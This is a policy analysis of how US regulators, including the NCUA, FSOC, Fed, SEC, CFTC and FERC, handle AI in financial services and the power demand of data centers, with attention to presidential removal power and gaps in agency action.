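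The NCUA is in a weaker position than the bank regulators. GAO identified two problems at the agency in its 2025 study, *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services*. The first, which MeriTalk quotes, is that the NCUA's guidance on model risk is too limited in scope and detail to help its staff or credit unions manage AI models. This is an action gap because the NCUA can fix it itself by writing better guidance.

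The second problem is that the NCUA cannot examine technology service providers, even though credit unions increasingly rely on them for AI. Congress gave it this power in 1998, when regulators feared that computer systems would fail at the start of 2000, and let it expire at the end of 2001. GAO suggested in 2015 that Congress consider restoring the power, but as of February 2025 Congress had not done so. The NCUA can ask credit unions about their vendors and ask vendors to cooperate, but vendors may refuse.

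*AI in Credit Unions*, from the trade publication The Credit Union Connection, warns against rushing to give the NCUA more authority and more of members' money. Cost is a fair concern, because credit unions pay for the NCUA through fees. But hundreds of credit unions may use the same vendor, and one federal examination of that vendor could replace many separate checks by small institutions that lack the expertise.

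The NCUA also shows the limits of the removal power. In April 2025, President Trump fired both Democrats on its three-member board, leaving the Republican chair, Kyle Hauptman, as the only member. The firings made it easier for the president to control the board's position on vendor oversight, but they gave the agency no new power over vendors. An attorney general could argue that a broad reading of the Federal Credit Union Act already provides that power, but the expired law would undercut the argument. Congress would have had no reason to grant the power for a few years if the agency already had it.

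GAO also reported that the regulators themselves use AI to spot risks, reporting errors and possible violations. Most told GAO that their staff do not rely on AI output as the sole basis for a decision.

### The Oversight Council and models that find software flaws

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can make recommendations to these agencies but cannot order them to act. Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets it formally recommend stricter standards, but its staff described that process as "rarely used" at a meeting in December 2025. They proposed adding a simpler process, in which the Council would vote to ask an agency in writing to address a risk. The meeting's minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025) also describe the Council's use of a stronger power, placing a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies in 2013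 and 2014, but a court reversed its decision on the insurer MetLife, and the Council later reversed the others. Dodd-Frank limits this power to companies that do mostly financial business, so the Council could not use it on a typical AI developer, even if many banks depended on the developer's model.

The Council set up an AI working group in late 2025 to help regulators adopt AI, find rules that hinder financial firms' responsible use of it, and assess what it means for financial stability. At the December meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and encouraged the member agencies to eliminate regulations that might discourage experiments with AI. He told Congress in February 2026 that he wanted adoption to be "gradual" but eventually "robust", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

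The Council and the Treasury then held four roundtables with banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. At the April session, participants asked for consistent rules on reporting cyber incidents, a shared vocabulary for agentic AI, and ways for regulators and firms to exchange more information. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), participants at the May session wanted regulators to start discussing who is liable when an AI agent buys something on a customer's behalf. The Treasury intended to use the discussions mainly to recommend ways to remove barriers to innovation. The working group briefed the Council in July (U.S. Treasury, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026*, 2026).

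In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Banks could use such a model to find and fix their own flaws, but criminals could use it to break in, and large banks run a lot of old software. Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, called in the largest banks that month to discuss it, before the working group had acted. They did this by invitation, without a rule or formal recommendation, which shows how quickly officials can warn banks when they want to.

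Smaller banks were at a disadvantage. Bowman acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos, and participants in the May roundtable suggested forums on AI access for smaller institutions. If only the largest banks can test their systems with the best model, the others face the same attackers with less knowledge of their own weaknesses. The problem is partly a lack of information, which the Treasury's later clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity may reduce.

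Examining these weaknesses better creates another risk, because an examiner's file may list a bank's unrepaired flaws. In July the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC issued a joint statement on highly sensitive information. The agencies kept their right to see this information at all times during an examination, and promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents it (Federal Reserve, 2026).

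Official assessments of the danger differ. On 29 September the Council heard that the financial system "remains resilient", according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). Six weeks later, International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) covered a Fed survey in which 87% of respondents called AI a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The survey measures worry and does not estimate losses. The rise came while the agencies were loosening their supervision.

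### Does bank supervision deserve the Fed's protection?

The Federal Reserve Act's removal protection covers all of a governor's work. A president who fired a governor over a vote on bank supervision would also remove that person from votes on interest rates. The Trump administration had already tried to separate the two roles by exempting only monetary policy from its 2025 order on White House review. *Cook* left that distinction alone and protected governors in both roles.

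The main argument against sheltering the Fed's supervision from presidential control is that the OCC and the FDIC do nearly the same work under leaders whom the president can probably fire. If voters may hold a president responsible for how examiners treat AI lending at a national bank, it is hard to see why a state-chartered member bank, which the Fed supervises, should be different. The historical argument in *Cook* is also weakest for supervision because, as Justice Thomas noted, the early national banks had no such role.

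Defenders of shielding the Fed's bank supervision from presidential control argue that a central bank lends to troubled banks in a crisis and learns through supervision which ones are sound. They also point to Britain, which moved bank supervision out of the Bank of England in 1998 and moved most of it back in 2013, after the arrangement had worked badly in the financial crisis. Their third argument is that a president who controlled supervisors could press them to favor certain borrowers or go easy on friendly banks, though that danger exists equally at the OCC and the FDIC.

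The third and strongest reply is that a president angry about interest rates could fire a governor and use a dispute over supervision as a pretext, perhaps one about the handling of a bank's AI system. Courts would struggle to tell the real reason from the stated one. As long as the same seven governors handle both supervision and monetary policy, ending their protection from removal over supervision would weaken it for monetary policy too. Congress could avoid this by moving supervision to another agency, but neither the president nor the courts can easily do so alone.

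A president can influence the Fed's supervision without firing a governor. The president picks the vice chair for supervision from among the governors, with the Senate's consent, for a four-year term. The statute provides for removing governors "for cause" but does not address whether the president may strip the vice chair of that title while leaving them on the Board. In early 2025 Michael Barr, whom President Biden had chosen, gave up the post to avoid a legal dispute over it and stayed on as a governor. Trump then chose Bowman, who was already on the Board.

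Bowman's policies have since been close to the Treasury's. She has moved supervision toward material financial risks, and in July 2026 she called for lighter oversight of smaller institutions that use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026). Barr has continued to speak about the dangers of AI. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), given in November, was his fourth speech in a year to focus entirely on AI. His protection from removal lets him say what he thinks, but he has one of seven votes and no longer runs supervision.

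### When the agencies do not all sign

No law requires the bank regulators to issue joint guidance on AI. Each can issue its own guidance under its own powers, but joint guidance needs the agreement of every agency that issues it. On models and supervision, the regulators have sometimes fully agreed, sometimes partly agreed and sometimes acted separately.

| Date | Measure | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
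| April 2011 | Guidance on model risk | Fed and OCC; the FDIC followed in 2017 |
| April 2026 | Revised guidance, leaving out generative and agentic AI | Fed, OCC and FDIC |
| August 2026 | Rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice" | OCC and FDIC |
| November 2026 | Examiner framework for generative and agentic AI | OCC |

The August rule shows how a split can affect AI. OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) explains that the OCC and the FDIC wanted examiners to focus on material financial risks and compliance with the law. A lending model that causes a bank heavy losses would still fall within that focus. A fraud model that wrongly blocks thousands of customers' cards may not, if it barely affects the bank's finances and breaks no law. A narrower definition of unsafe or unsound practices matters more than it would have before, because the 2026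 model guidance leaves such practices as one of only two grounds for acting on badly managed models.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October 2026 to scrap recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Such limits create an action gap that the regulators chose. A president who opposed the limits could replace the Comptroller and the FDIC's leaders, and their successors could start work on a new rule. At the Fed, the president would have to wait for vacancies or persuade the governors.

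A lasting disagreement between the Fed and the OCC would give banks different AI standards depending on their charters, and some might switch charters to get the easier standard. Large groups would have less to gain from switching because the OCC often supervises the main bank while the Fed supervises the parent company. If the bank and its parent use the same AI platform, the group has to satisfy both regulators. Smaller state banks don't have this overlap, so the difference would affect them more.

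Congress could prevent this by requiring a joint rule, but an earlier requirement of this kind led to long delays. In 2010 it gave six agencies, including the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA, nine months to agree on joint rules for bankers' incentive pay. In 2024 some of them were still issuing new proposals, and the Fed had not joined. Under a similar requirement for AI, the president could replace reluctant leaders at the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA, but a majority of the Fed's governors could hold up the rule for as long as they stayed in office.

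## The SEC and CFTC: AI policy that changed with the chair

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules to stop brokers and investment advisers from using software that steers customers toward whatever earns the firm the most. It withdrew them in June 2025, after a new president had picked a new chair and Republicans had replaced Democrats as the majority. The president did not remove any commissioners to bring about this change. Both the SEC and the CFTC have since lost commissioners, and in early December 2026 they had three between them, all Republicans, in ten seats.

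### What the 2023 proposal would have required

The SEC's interest grew out of trading apps. In 2021 it asked the public about features such as game-like prompts and push notifications, and received more than 2,300 comments. One game designer wrote that friends who used the apps talked more like gamblers than investors.

The SEC's proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), would have applied whenever a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or optimizes for investors' behavior or results. An investor interaction included almost any communication with a customer, as well as trading on the customer's behalf. The rules would have covered only the retail customers of brokers, but all clients of advisers and the investors in the funds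 those advisers advise.

A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. **Identify conflicts.** Test the technology and find out whether it takes the firm's own interests into account.
2. **Judge their effect.** Decide whether the conflict puts the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
3. **Remove the effect.** If it does, eliminate the conflict or neutralize it.

Firms would also have needed written procedures, yearly reviews and records for SEC examiners.

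Existing rules often let a firm address a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC argued that disclosure would not work here because an accurate description of a complex model that keeps learning would be long, technical and always changing. It also warned firms about "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can trace. A firm that could not identify the conflicts in such a model would have had to modify it or stop using it with investors, even if a vendor had built it.

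### One trading app under the proposal

The SEC's own examples show how the rules would have divided up the features of a typical app.

| Feature | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screen showing the balance and past returns | No | It only informs the customer |
| Chatbot that resets passwords | No | It gives basic customer service |
| Chatbot that answers questions about when to buy a fund | Yes | It guides an investment decision |
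| Model that picks which notification each customer gets | Yes | It prompts customers to trade |
| Software that routes orders to trading firms | No | It does not communicate with the customer |

Suppose the broker earns $1 whenever a customer trades an option, and nothing when the customer leaves money in an index fund. It trains its notification model to maximize revenue. In a test, 10,000 customers receive an alert about options on a stock they own, and another 10,000 receive a reminder about their monthly deposit. The alert leads to 900 options trades and the reminder to 200. If customers lose an average of $4 per options trade, the extra 700 trades earn the broker $700 and cost its customers $2,800. The model learns to send the options alert to everyone.

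The model's goal was revenue, which is the firm's interest, so the broker would have identified a conflict, and the test would have shown that the revenue came at customers' expense. The broker could then have trained the model on a different goal, such as whether customers reach the savings target they set, or kept revenue in the model but offset it so that it no longer affected which message went out. Disclosing in the terms of service that the broker profits from options would not have been enough.

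The example also shows a gap in existing law. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Some commenters pointed out to the SEC that the rule does not apply to brokers whose customers make their own choices. It may therefore not cover a notification that nudges someone to trade without recommending anything.

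### Breadth, cost and legal authority

Critics' best argument was that the definitions were too broad. Lawyers at Sidley Austin (Callcott, Baris and colleagues, in *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*) wrote that covered technology went well beyond what most observers would call predictive analytics. A law firm commentary, Mondaq's *Broker-Dealers and Advisers Beware*, warned that the rules could capture almost every communication with a retail customer, advisory client or fund investor. The SEC's examples support this criticism, since they include a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to suggest a mix of assets and an off-the-shelf language tool that drafts advertisements. The SEC had chosen broad wording so that the rules would cover future technology too. It also asked commenters whether to limit the rules to AI and predictive analytics, or to tools that give advice. Either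 limit would have met much of the objection.

The proposal's breadth would have made it burdensome. According to Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, it would have required extensive testing and governance from firms and shifted the law's focus from disclosing conflicts to eliminating them. The SEC would have allowed simpler checks for simple tools, so a small adviser with one spreadsheet might have been able to comply. Compliance would have been harder for a firm that licensed a large language model. The SEC noted that a firm may struggle to know what is in a model's training data if the developer trained it on the entire internet.

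The SEC based its proposal on a power that Congress gave it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to restrict conflicts of interest it considers contrary to the public interest. Mondaq found it notable that the SEC used this power over advisers instead of its older antifraud power, although the rules would have worked like antifraud rules. Doubt about the SEC's authority grew in June 2024, when a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down separate SEC rules on private funds and read the Dodd-Frank provision as protecting retail customers. The proposal's coverage of private fund investors would probably have failed in that court, but its coverage of retail customers, including those using the trading app, had a much firmer legal basis.

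### A reversal without a dismissal

The commission issued the proposal on a 3–2 vote, with the three Democrats in favor. At the same meeting it voted 5–0 for a narrower proposal on advisers who operate only through the internet (Powell, 2023). The SEC adopted the narrower proposal as a final rule in March 2024 but never finished the other. By the middle of that year its published agenda had moved the subject back to the proposal stage, so the Democratic majority had not settled on a final version when it lost power.

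Gary Gensler, the Democratic chair, left on 20 January 2025, as chairs customarily do when the other party takes the White House. Another Democrat, Jaime Lizárraga, had resigned a few days earlier. President Trump named Mark Uyeda, who had voted against the proposal, as acting chair, and the Senate then confirmed Paul Atkins as permanent chair. On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* connects the withdrawals to Atkins's regulatory philosophy and the administration's wider overhaul. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the commission said it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

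A Republican chair could have stopped the proposal even if Gensler and Lizárraga had stayed as ordinary commissioners. Their terms ran to 2026 and 2027, so Democrats would have kept three of the five votes and could have blocked a formal withdrawal. But the chair could have kept the proposal off the agenda, with the same result for people using trading apps. The power to fire commissioners would have mattered more if the SEC had already adopted the rules, because repealing them would have taken a majority and a full rulemaking.

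The withdrawal created an action gap for retail customers, because the SEC probably had the power to regulate these prompts and chose not to. Trump's election explains the timing, but the proposal was broad enough that the new majority had a good reason to drop it.

### What the SEC and CFTC kept doing about AI

The SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI under both parties. In March 2024 it settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it fed their personal data into AI that chose investments, but it had no such system. In April 2025, while Uyeda was acting chair, the SEC sued the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers completed most of them by hand.

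These cases need no new rule because they rest on long-standing bans on deceiving investors. They also address a different problem from the 2023 proposal, since Delphia's promised AI did not exist, while customers in the trading app example lose money because the AI works as the broker intended. Antifraud law can apply to this kind of conflict of interest if the firm hides it. In 2022 the SEC settled a case against Charles Schwab over a "no fee" automated adviser that kept part of clients' money in cash, allegedly because the cash guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. A firm that disclosed the arrangement would have been much harder to sue.

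The SEC's other AI work since 2025 has been about fraud, examinations and its own efficiency. Uyeda set up an enforcement unit for cyber and emerging technologies in February 2025, with fraud involving AI among its priorities. Atkins created a task force that August to speed up the agency's use of AI. The SEC also told firms that its examiners would check in fiscal year 2026 whether the firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether they supervised the AI they used.

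The CFTC took a lighter approach from the beginning. On 5 December 2024, its staff issued an advisory (CFTC, 2024) to remind exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers that existing rules apply whether or not they use AI. An exchange that uses AI to anticipate orders and allocate computing power must still run an open and competitive market. A clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, remains responsible for an AI system it buys from a vendor. A fund operator that drafts account statements with generative AI must still meet every disclosure requirement.

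The advisory creates no binding rules and gives only the views of four staff divisions. That limits its force, but it also makes a change of chair matter less, because the duties it lists apply even if staff withdraw it. Under one of these duties, which can narrow an information gap, exchanges and clearinghouses must tell CFTC staff in advance about material changes to automated systems that could affect reliability. This would include many new AI systems.

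President Biden's encouragement may have had a small effect on the CFTC's advisory. Staff borrowed its definition of AI from his 2023 order and listed the order among their sources. But the agency also had its own reasons. Then-chair Rostin Behnam credited months of work by a staff task force he had created (Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*). Commissioner Kristin Johnson also issued a supporting statement (Gilman (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*).

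### Three commissioners for ten seats

Members of both commissions left without being dismissed. At the SEC, the last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026 after her term had expired, and the Republican Hester Peirce left for an academic post in October. The CFTC's members resigned one after another in 2025. In November 2026, Trump nominated two people to each commission, including his first Democratic nominees to either since returning to office (Almazora, 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats*).

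| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Members in early December 2026 | 2 of 5: Paul Atkins (chair) and Mark Uyeda | 1 of 5: Michael Selig (chair) |
| Party | Both Republican | Republican |
| Nominees | Kristin Johnson (Democrat), Steven Levine (Republican) | Matthew Rowland (Democrat), Nathan Anonick (Republican) |
| Balance if the Senate confirms them | 3 Republicans, 1 Democrat | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat |

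The Senate Banking Committee backed both SEC nominees 24–0 on 1 December. If the full Senate doesn't vote before the new Congress convenes in January, the nominations will generally go back to the White House (EconoTimes, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote*, 2026). The CFTC nominees have also cleared their committee and await confirmation votes (EconoTimes, *Rowland and Anonick CFTC Nominations Advance, Awaiting Confirmation Votes*, 2026).

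A small commission can still make rules. The law that created the CFTC lets the remaining members use all its powers despite vacancies, so Selig can propose and adopt an AI rule alone, subject to public comment and White House review. The SEC's two members must agree on most matters. But days before Peirce left, the SEC changed its quorum rule so that one commissioner can act when the other has to stay out of a case. Almazora reports that critics fear the change could speed up a proposal letting advisers to registered funds charge performance fees.

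Lothian (2026), in *The CFTM's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, argued that putting the CFTC's power in one person's hands invites lobbying, instability and lawsuits. The statute's wording on vacancies gives the agency a good defense against lawsuits over its size. The concern about lobbying is more serious, because a company needs to persuade only the chair.

The CFTC also loses expertise with only one commissioner left. Individual commissioners traditionally sponsor its advisory committees, and staff drew on two of these, on market risk and on technology, for the 2024 AI advisory. The remaining commissioner must also divide their attention between AI and crypto assets. Both agencies have been writing crypto policy since a bill to divide that field between them stalled in the Senate in September 2026.

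### What removal at will adds

Choosing the chair gave Trump control of the SEC's agenda on his first day in office. After *Slaughter*, he can probably fire its other members too, but this mainly saves time, since one SEC term ends each June. A commissioner may stay on for a while after a term ends if nobody has taken the seat. Crenshaw did so for almost a year of Trump's second term, but a president could now remove a commissioner in that position within a day.

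The time saved would matter most to a president who wanted new AI rules and inherited a hostile majority. Under the SEC's flexible quorum, firing the opponents would be enough to gain a majority. The next president could do the same, so firms might face an AI rule and its repeal within a few years. A firm that expects this has less reason to spend money on testing its models.

Firing Crenshaw in 2025 would not have changed the vote on the AI proposal, because Republicans already had a majority, but it would have removed the only commissioner likely to object in public. Minority commissioners see staff drafts and hear arguments that outsiders do not, and their dissents can show where a policy is weak. In 2023 Peirce and Uyeda both published their objections to the proposal. Anyone who read them could see that a Republican majority would probably withdraw it, as happened in 2025.

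Dissents are often partisan, and public comments and congressional hearings also bring out disagreement. Senators asked the SEC nominees about AI in November 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who takes over the Banking Committee in January, has put AI on her agenda. But senators have to know what to ask, and a dissenting commissioner can often point them to the problem. If the Senate confirms Johnson, she will be the SEC's only Democrat, and the president will probably be free to dismiss her for disagreeing about AI.

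## FERC and the power supply of data centers

The SEC and the CFTC have mostly relied on their existing rules for AI, but FERC has been changing the terms on which data centers get electricity. In June 2026 it told six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for very large customers, and in July it ordered work on reliability standards that would bind data centers directly. The energy secretary prompted part of this under a 1977 law that lets the secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to FERC.

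An express for-cause clause protects FERC's members from removal, unlike members of the SEC and the CFTC, so *Slaughter* could change more at FERC. The commission's work so far deals with how quickly data centers connect, who pays for the wires and whether the sites disturb the grid, not with what the AI inside them does.

### What FERC controls and what states control

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over wholesale sales of electricity, in which the buyer resells the power, and over transmission between states. FERC must keep the rates and terms just and reasonable. States control retail sales to final customers, local distribution lines, power plants and most decisions about where to build. Since 2005 FERC has also approved mandatory reliability standards for the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes and enforces them under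 FERC's supervision.

A data center usually buys its power at retail, which states regulate. But a site that draws as much power as a city also affects interstate transmission, which FERC regulates. Its local utility therefore asks for transmission service on its behalf, and engineers study whether the lines can carry the extra power. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM Interconnection, FERC claimed exclusive authority over that study. It reasoned that the study determines which upgrades the grid needs, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. FERC did not settle how far its authority extends over the rest of the process.

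For a 300-megawatt (MW) data center in PJM's region, the main decisions divide as follows.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Where may the owner build? | State and local authorities |
| Who may sell it power, and on what retail terms? | The state |
| Can the transmission lines carry the extra power? | The grid operator or the line's owner, under procedures that FERC approves |
| How do upgrade costs enter transmission rates? | FERC |
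| Does anyone build new power plants to supply it? | Power companies, subject to state authority over plants |
| Must it stay connected when the voltage dips? | No binding federal standard yet |

Upgrade costs are large, and many customers share them. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of demand growth in the area around Dominion, a Virginia utility, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Most of that growth came from data centers. The investment averages $1.2 million per megawatt, or $360 million for a 300 MW site. If the site later uses half the power it requested, other customers may have to pay for unneeded lines. Several states have adopted special retail rates to prevent this, but cooperatives and other wholesale customers argued that those rates do not protect them.

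FERC does not regulate wholesale power sales within the main Texas grid, which covers most of the state, but NERC's reliability standards apply there.

### How data centers dropped off the grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, which makes the grid's frequency fall. Data centers create the opposite problem when a lot of their demand disappears at once, because frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

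On 10 July 2024, the grid in Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand in this way. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the loss to a failed lightning arrestor on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protective equipment cleared every fault correctly.

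All of the lost demand came from data centers, which disconnected on their own because their equipment switches to batteries or generators when the voltage falls. Many sites also count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. In this case the first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours, because staff must reconnect such sites by hand.

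The grid coped, though frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and operators switched off equipment that had been holding the voltage up. NERC was concerned that a larger loss might be harder to manage. One came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to leave the grid as well. According to PJM, its total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of 3.8%. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, and about two and a half times the size of the one in 2024.

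PJM's operators restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes NERC allows. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and should have stayed connected. Owners use these settings because a voltage dip can interrupt computers and cooling. But each owner protects only its own machines, and the grid is disrupted when many data centers disconnect in the same second.

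### Standards that do not yet bind data centers

The direct remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that equipment must stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wind and solar plants once had a similar problem, and PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. No federal standard requires this of data centers.

NERC's standards cover the planning, operation and security of the grid, including cybersecurity, but they bind only the kinds of company that NERC registers, such as utilities, grid operators and power plants. Data centers as such are not registered, so these standards don't require them to ride through a fault or to secure the systems that control their power demand against hackers. Ordinary business laws and contracts still apply to them.

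This is an action gap, because existing law already covers large data centers. NERC (2026) describes its authority as covering each "user, owner or operator" of the bulk power system, and a large data center is at least a user. NERC and FERC have moved in stages toward using this authority.

| Date | Step | Effect on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NERC asks whether large loads should have to register | None |
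| September 2025 | NERC issues recommendations on large loads | None directly |
| May 2026 | NERC issues an "essential action" alert | Indirect: companies already on the register must respond |
| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards and registration rules by 31 December | None until FERC approves them |
| August 2026 | NERC puts drafts out for comment and a ballot | None yet |
| Early 2027 | NERC's regional body for Texas expects FERC's approval | First binding duties likely to follow |

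Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains the limits of NERC's May alert. Registered companies that deal with data centers had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report their progress by 3 August. The alert could make a utility ask a data center for better information, but it did not require the data center to answer.

In its July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC set NERC a firm deadline, relying on a section of the Federal Power Act that lets the commission order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject. NERC had already planned to finish the standard by about that date. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) conclude in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that FERC mainly turned NERC's voluntary timetable into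 an obligation. FERC let NERC decide which sites are large enough to register. Once registered, a data center could face a penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, or about $47.5 million for one violation that lasts 30 days.

The standards due in December would not have prevented the July event, which happened six days after FERC's order. PJM expects the December standards to leave out ride-through requirements, which NERC plans to add in 2027. Texas RE, the NERC body for Texas, estimates that FERC will approve the first group in the first quarter of 2027.

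The power to fire FERC's commissioners would not let a president speed up the writing of reliability standards very much. FERC can tell NERC which problem to address and by when, and it can approve a standard or send it back. But NERC drafts the standards, with comments and ballots from the industry, and its board must approve them before they go to FERC. The president cannot dismiss NERC's board or staff.

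Grid operators can act more quickly through their own service terms. In January 2026 FERC approved new terms for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. A utility serving a large new load there must supply live data on it, let SPP disconnect it remotely, and follow ride-through guidelines. SPP also limits changes in the site's demand to 20 MW a minute unless it directs otherwise, so a 300 MW data center would need at least 15 minutes to shut down or start up. This limit cannot stop equipment that the owner has set badly from reacting to a fault.

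### One lever, two outcomes

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 lets the energy secretary propose a rule on any subject within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must take final action on the proposal, but it alone decides what that action is. Because the president can fire the secretary at will, the section gives the White House a formal way to put a subject before commissioners it could not command. Biden's January 2025 data center order did not use Section 403 and instead gave the grid work to the Energy Department.

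Rick Perry, President Trump's first energy secretary, used the power in September 2017 to propose that plants with 90 days of fuel on site, in practice mostly coal and nuclear plants, recover their full costs in certain markets. He gave FERC 60 days to act and later extended the deadline by 30. According to Axios, former commissioners of both parties, grid operators and free-market supporters opposed the plan.

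On 8 January 2018 all five commissioners rejected the Energy Department's grid resilience pricing proposal, although Trump had appointed four of them. The Federal Power Act lets FERC replace an existing rate or rule only after finding it unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and the commissioners concluded that the record did not show this. They asked the grid operators for information on how well their systems could withstand disruptions.

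Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, sent FERC a proposal on 23 October 2025 and asked for final action by 30 April 2026. The proposal was an advance notice, the stage before a proposed rule. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* sets out the main ideas, which apply to customers that need more than 20 MW.

- FERC would standardize how such customers connect to interstate transmission lines.
- Customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power might get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days.
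- Customers might pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and possibly recover some of it later through credits.
- Existing power plants that want to serve a new customer on the same site might first have to wait for grid upgrades.

Wright also wanted engineers to study large customers together with new power plants, because a data center and a nearby plant may need fewer grid upgrades together than they would separately.

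FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Technology companies and power producers complained of delays and unclear procedures, while cooperatives and consumer advocates feared higher bills. Both groups could support clearer rules, which made Wright's subject easier for FERC than Perry's had been.

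FERC still did not follow the secretary's timetable. On 16 April, two weeks before the deadline, it announced in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) that it would act by the end of June. It then issued orders to individual grid operators instead of a national rule.

| | Perry's proposal | Wright's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Higher payments to plants with stored fuel | Faster, more uniform connection of large customers |
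| Time limit | 60 days, extended by 30 | About six months |
| Commission when it responded | Three Republicans, two Democrats | Three Republicans, two Democrats |
| Response | Unanimous rejection and a request to grid operators for information | No national rule by June 2026, but orders telling grid operators to justify or change their terms |
| Legal position on removal | For-cause protection in force | Same, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* 11 days later |

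In both cases, FERC's members had formal protection and declined to adopt the secretary's plan. The outcomes differed mostly because FERC saw no proven need to subsidize coal and nuclear plants but agreed with Wright that data centers needed a better way to connect. It had also opened a case on data centers next to power plants in PJM's region in February 2025, eight months before his letter. Section 403 therefore did not give FERC the idea, but it probably made the commission work faster and on a wider scale.

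### The six orders and the grid operators' answers

On 18 June 2026 FERC sent a "show cause" order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, giving them 60 days to defend their existing terms or explain how they would change them. FERC told PJM that its terms appeared unjust and unreasonable because they did not make clear how PJM and its transmission owners would study requests for large customers. FERC suggested that a study take 60 to 90 days and that "large" mean a new site of 50 MW or more on a high-voltage line.

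FERC also wanted the operators to publish more about upgrade costs, draft a standard agreement to stop those costs from shifting to other customers, and offer a more flexible service to sites willing to limit their use. Each operator had 30 days to report how it would find enough power plants to serve the new demand. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for 30,000 MW of that growth.

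Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any operator's terms. But they put pressure on the operators, because FERC can impose its own terms once it finds the existing ones unjust. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte made the same point, calling it "a statement of duty" rather than a threat.

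Opinions differ on whether FERC resisted the administration. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, concluded that it stopped short of what the administration wanted. According to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, Mark Christie, the former Republican chair, praised FERC for avoiding the Energy Department's "very flawed regulation" and thought the orders would work faster. Both descriptions fit, since FERC rejected the secretary's method but pursued his aim.

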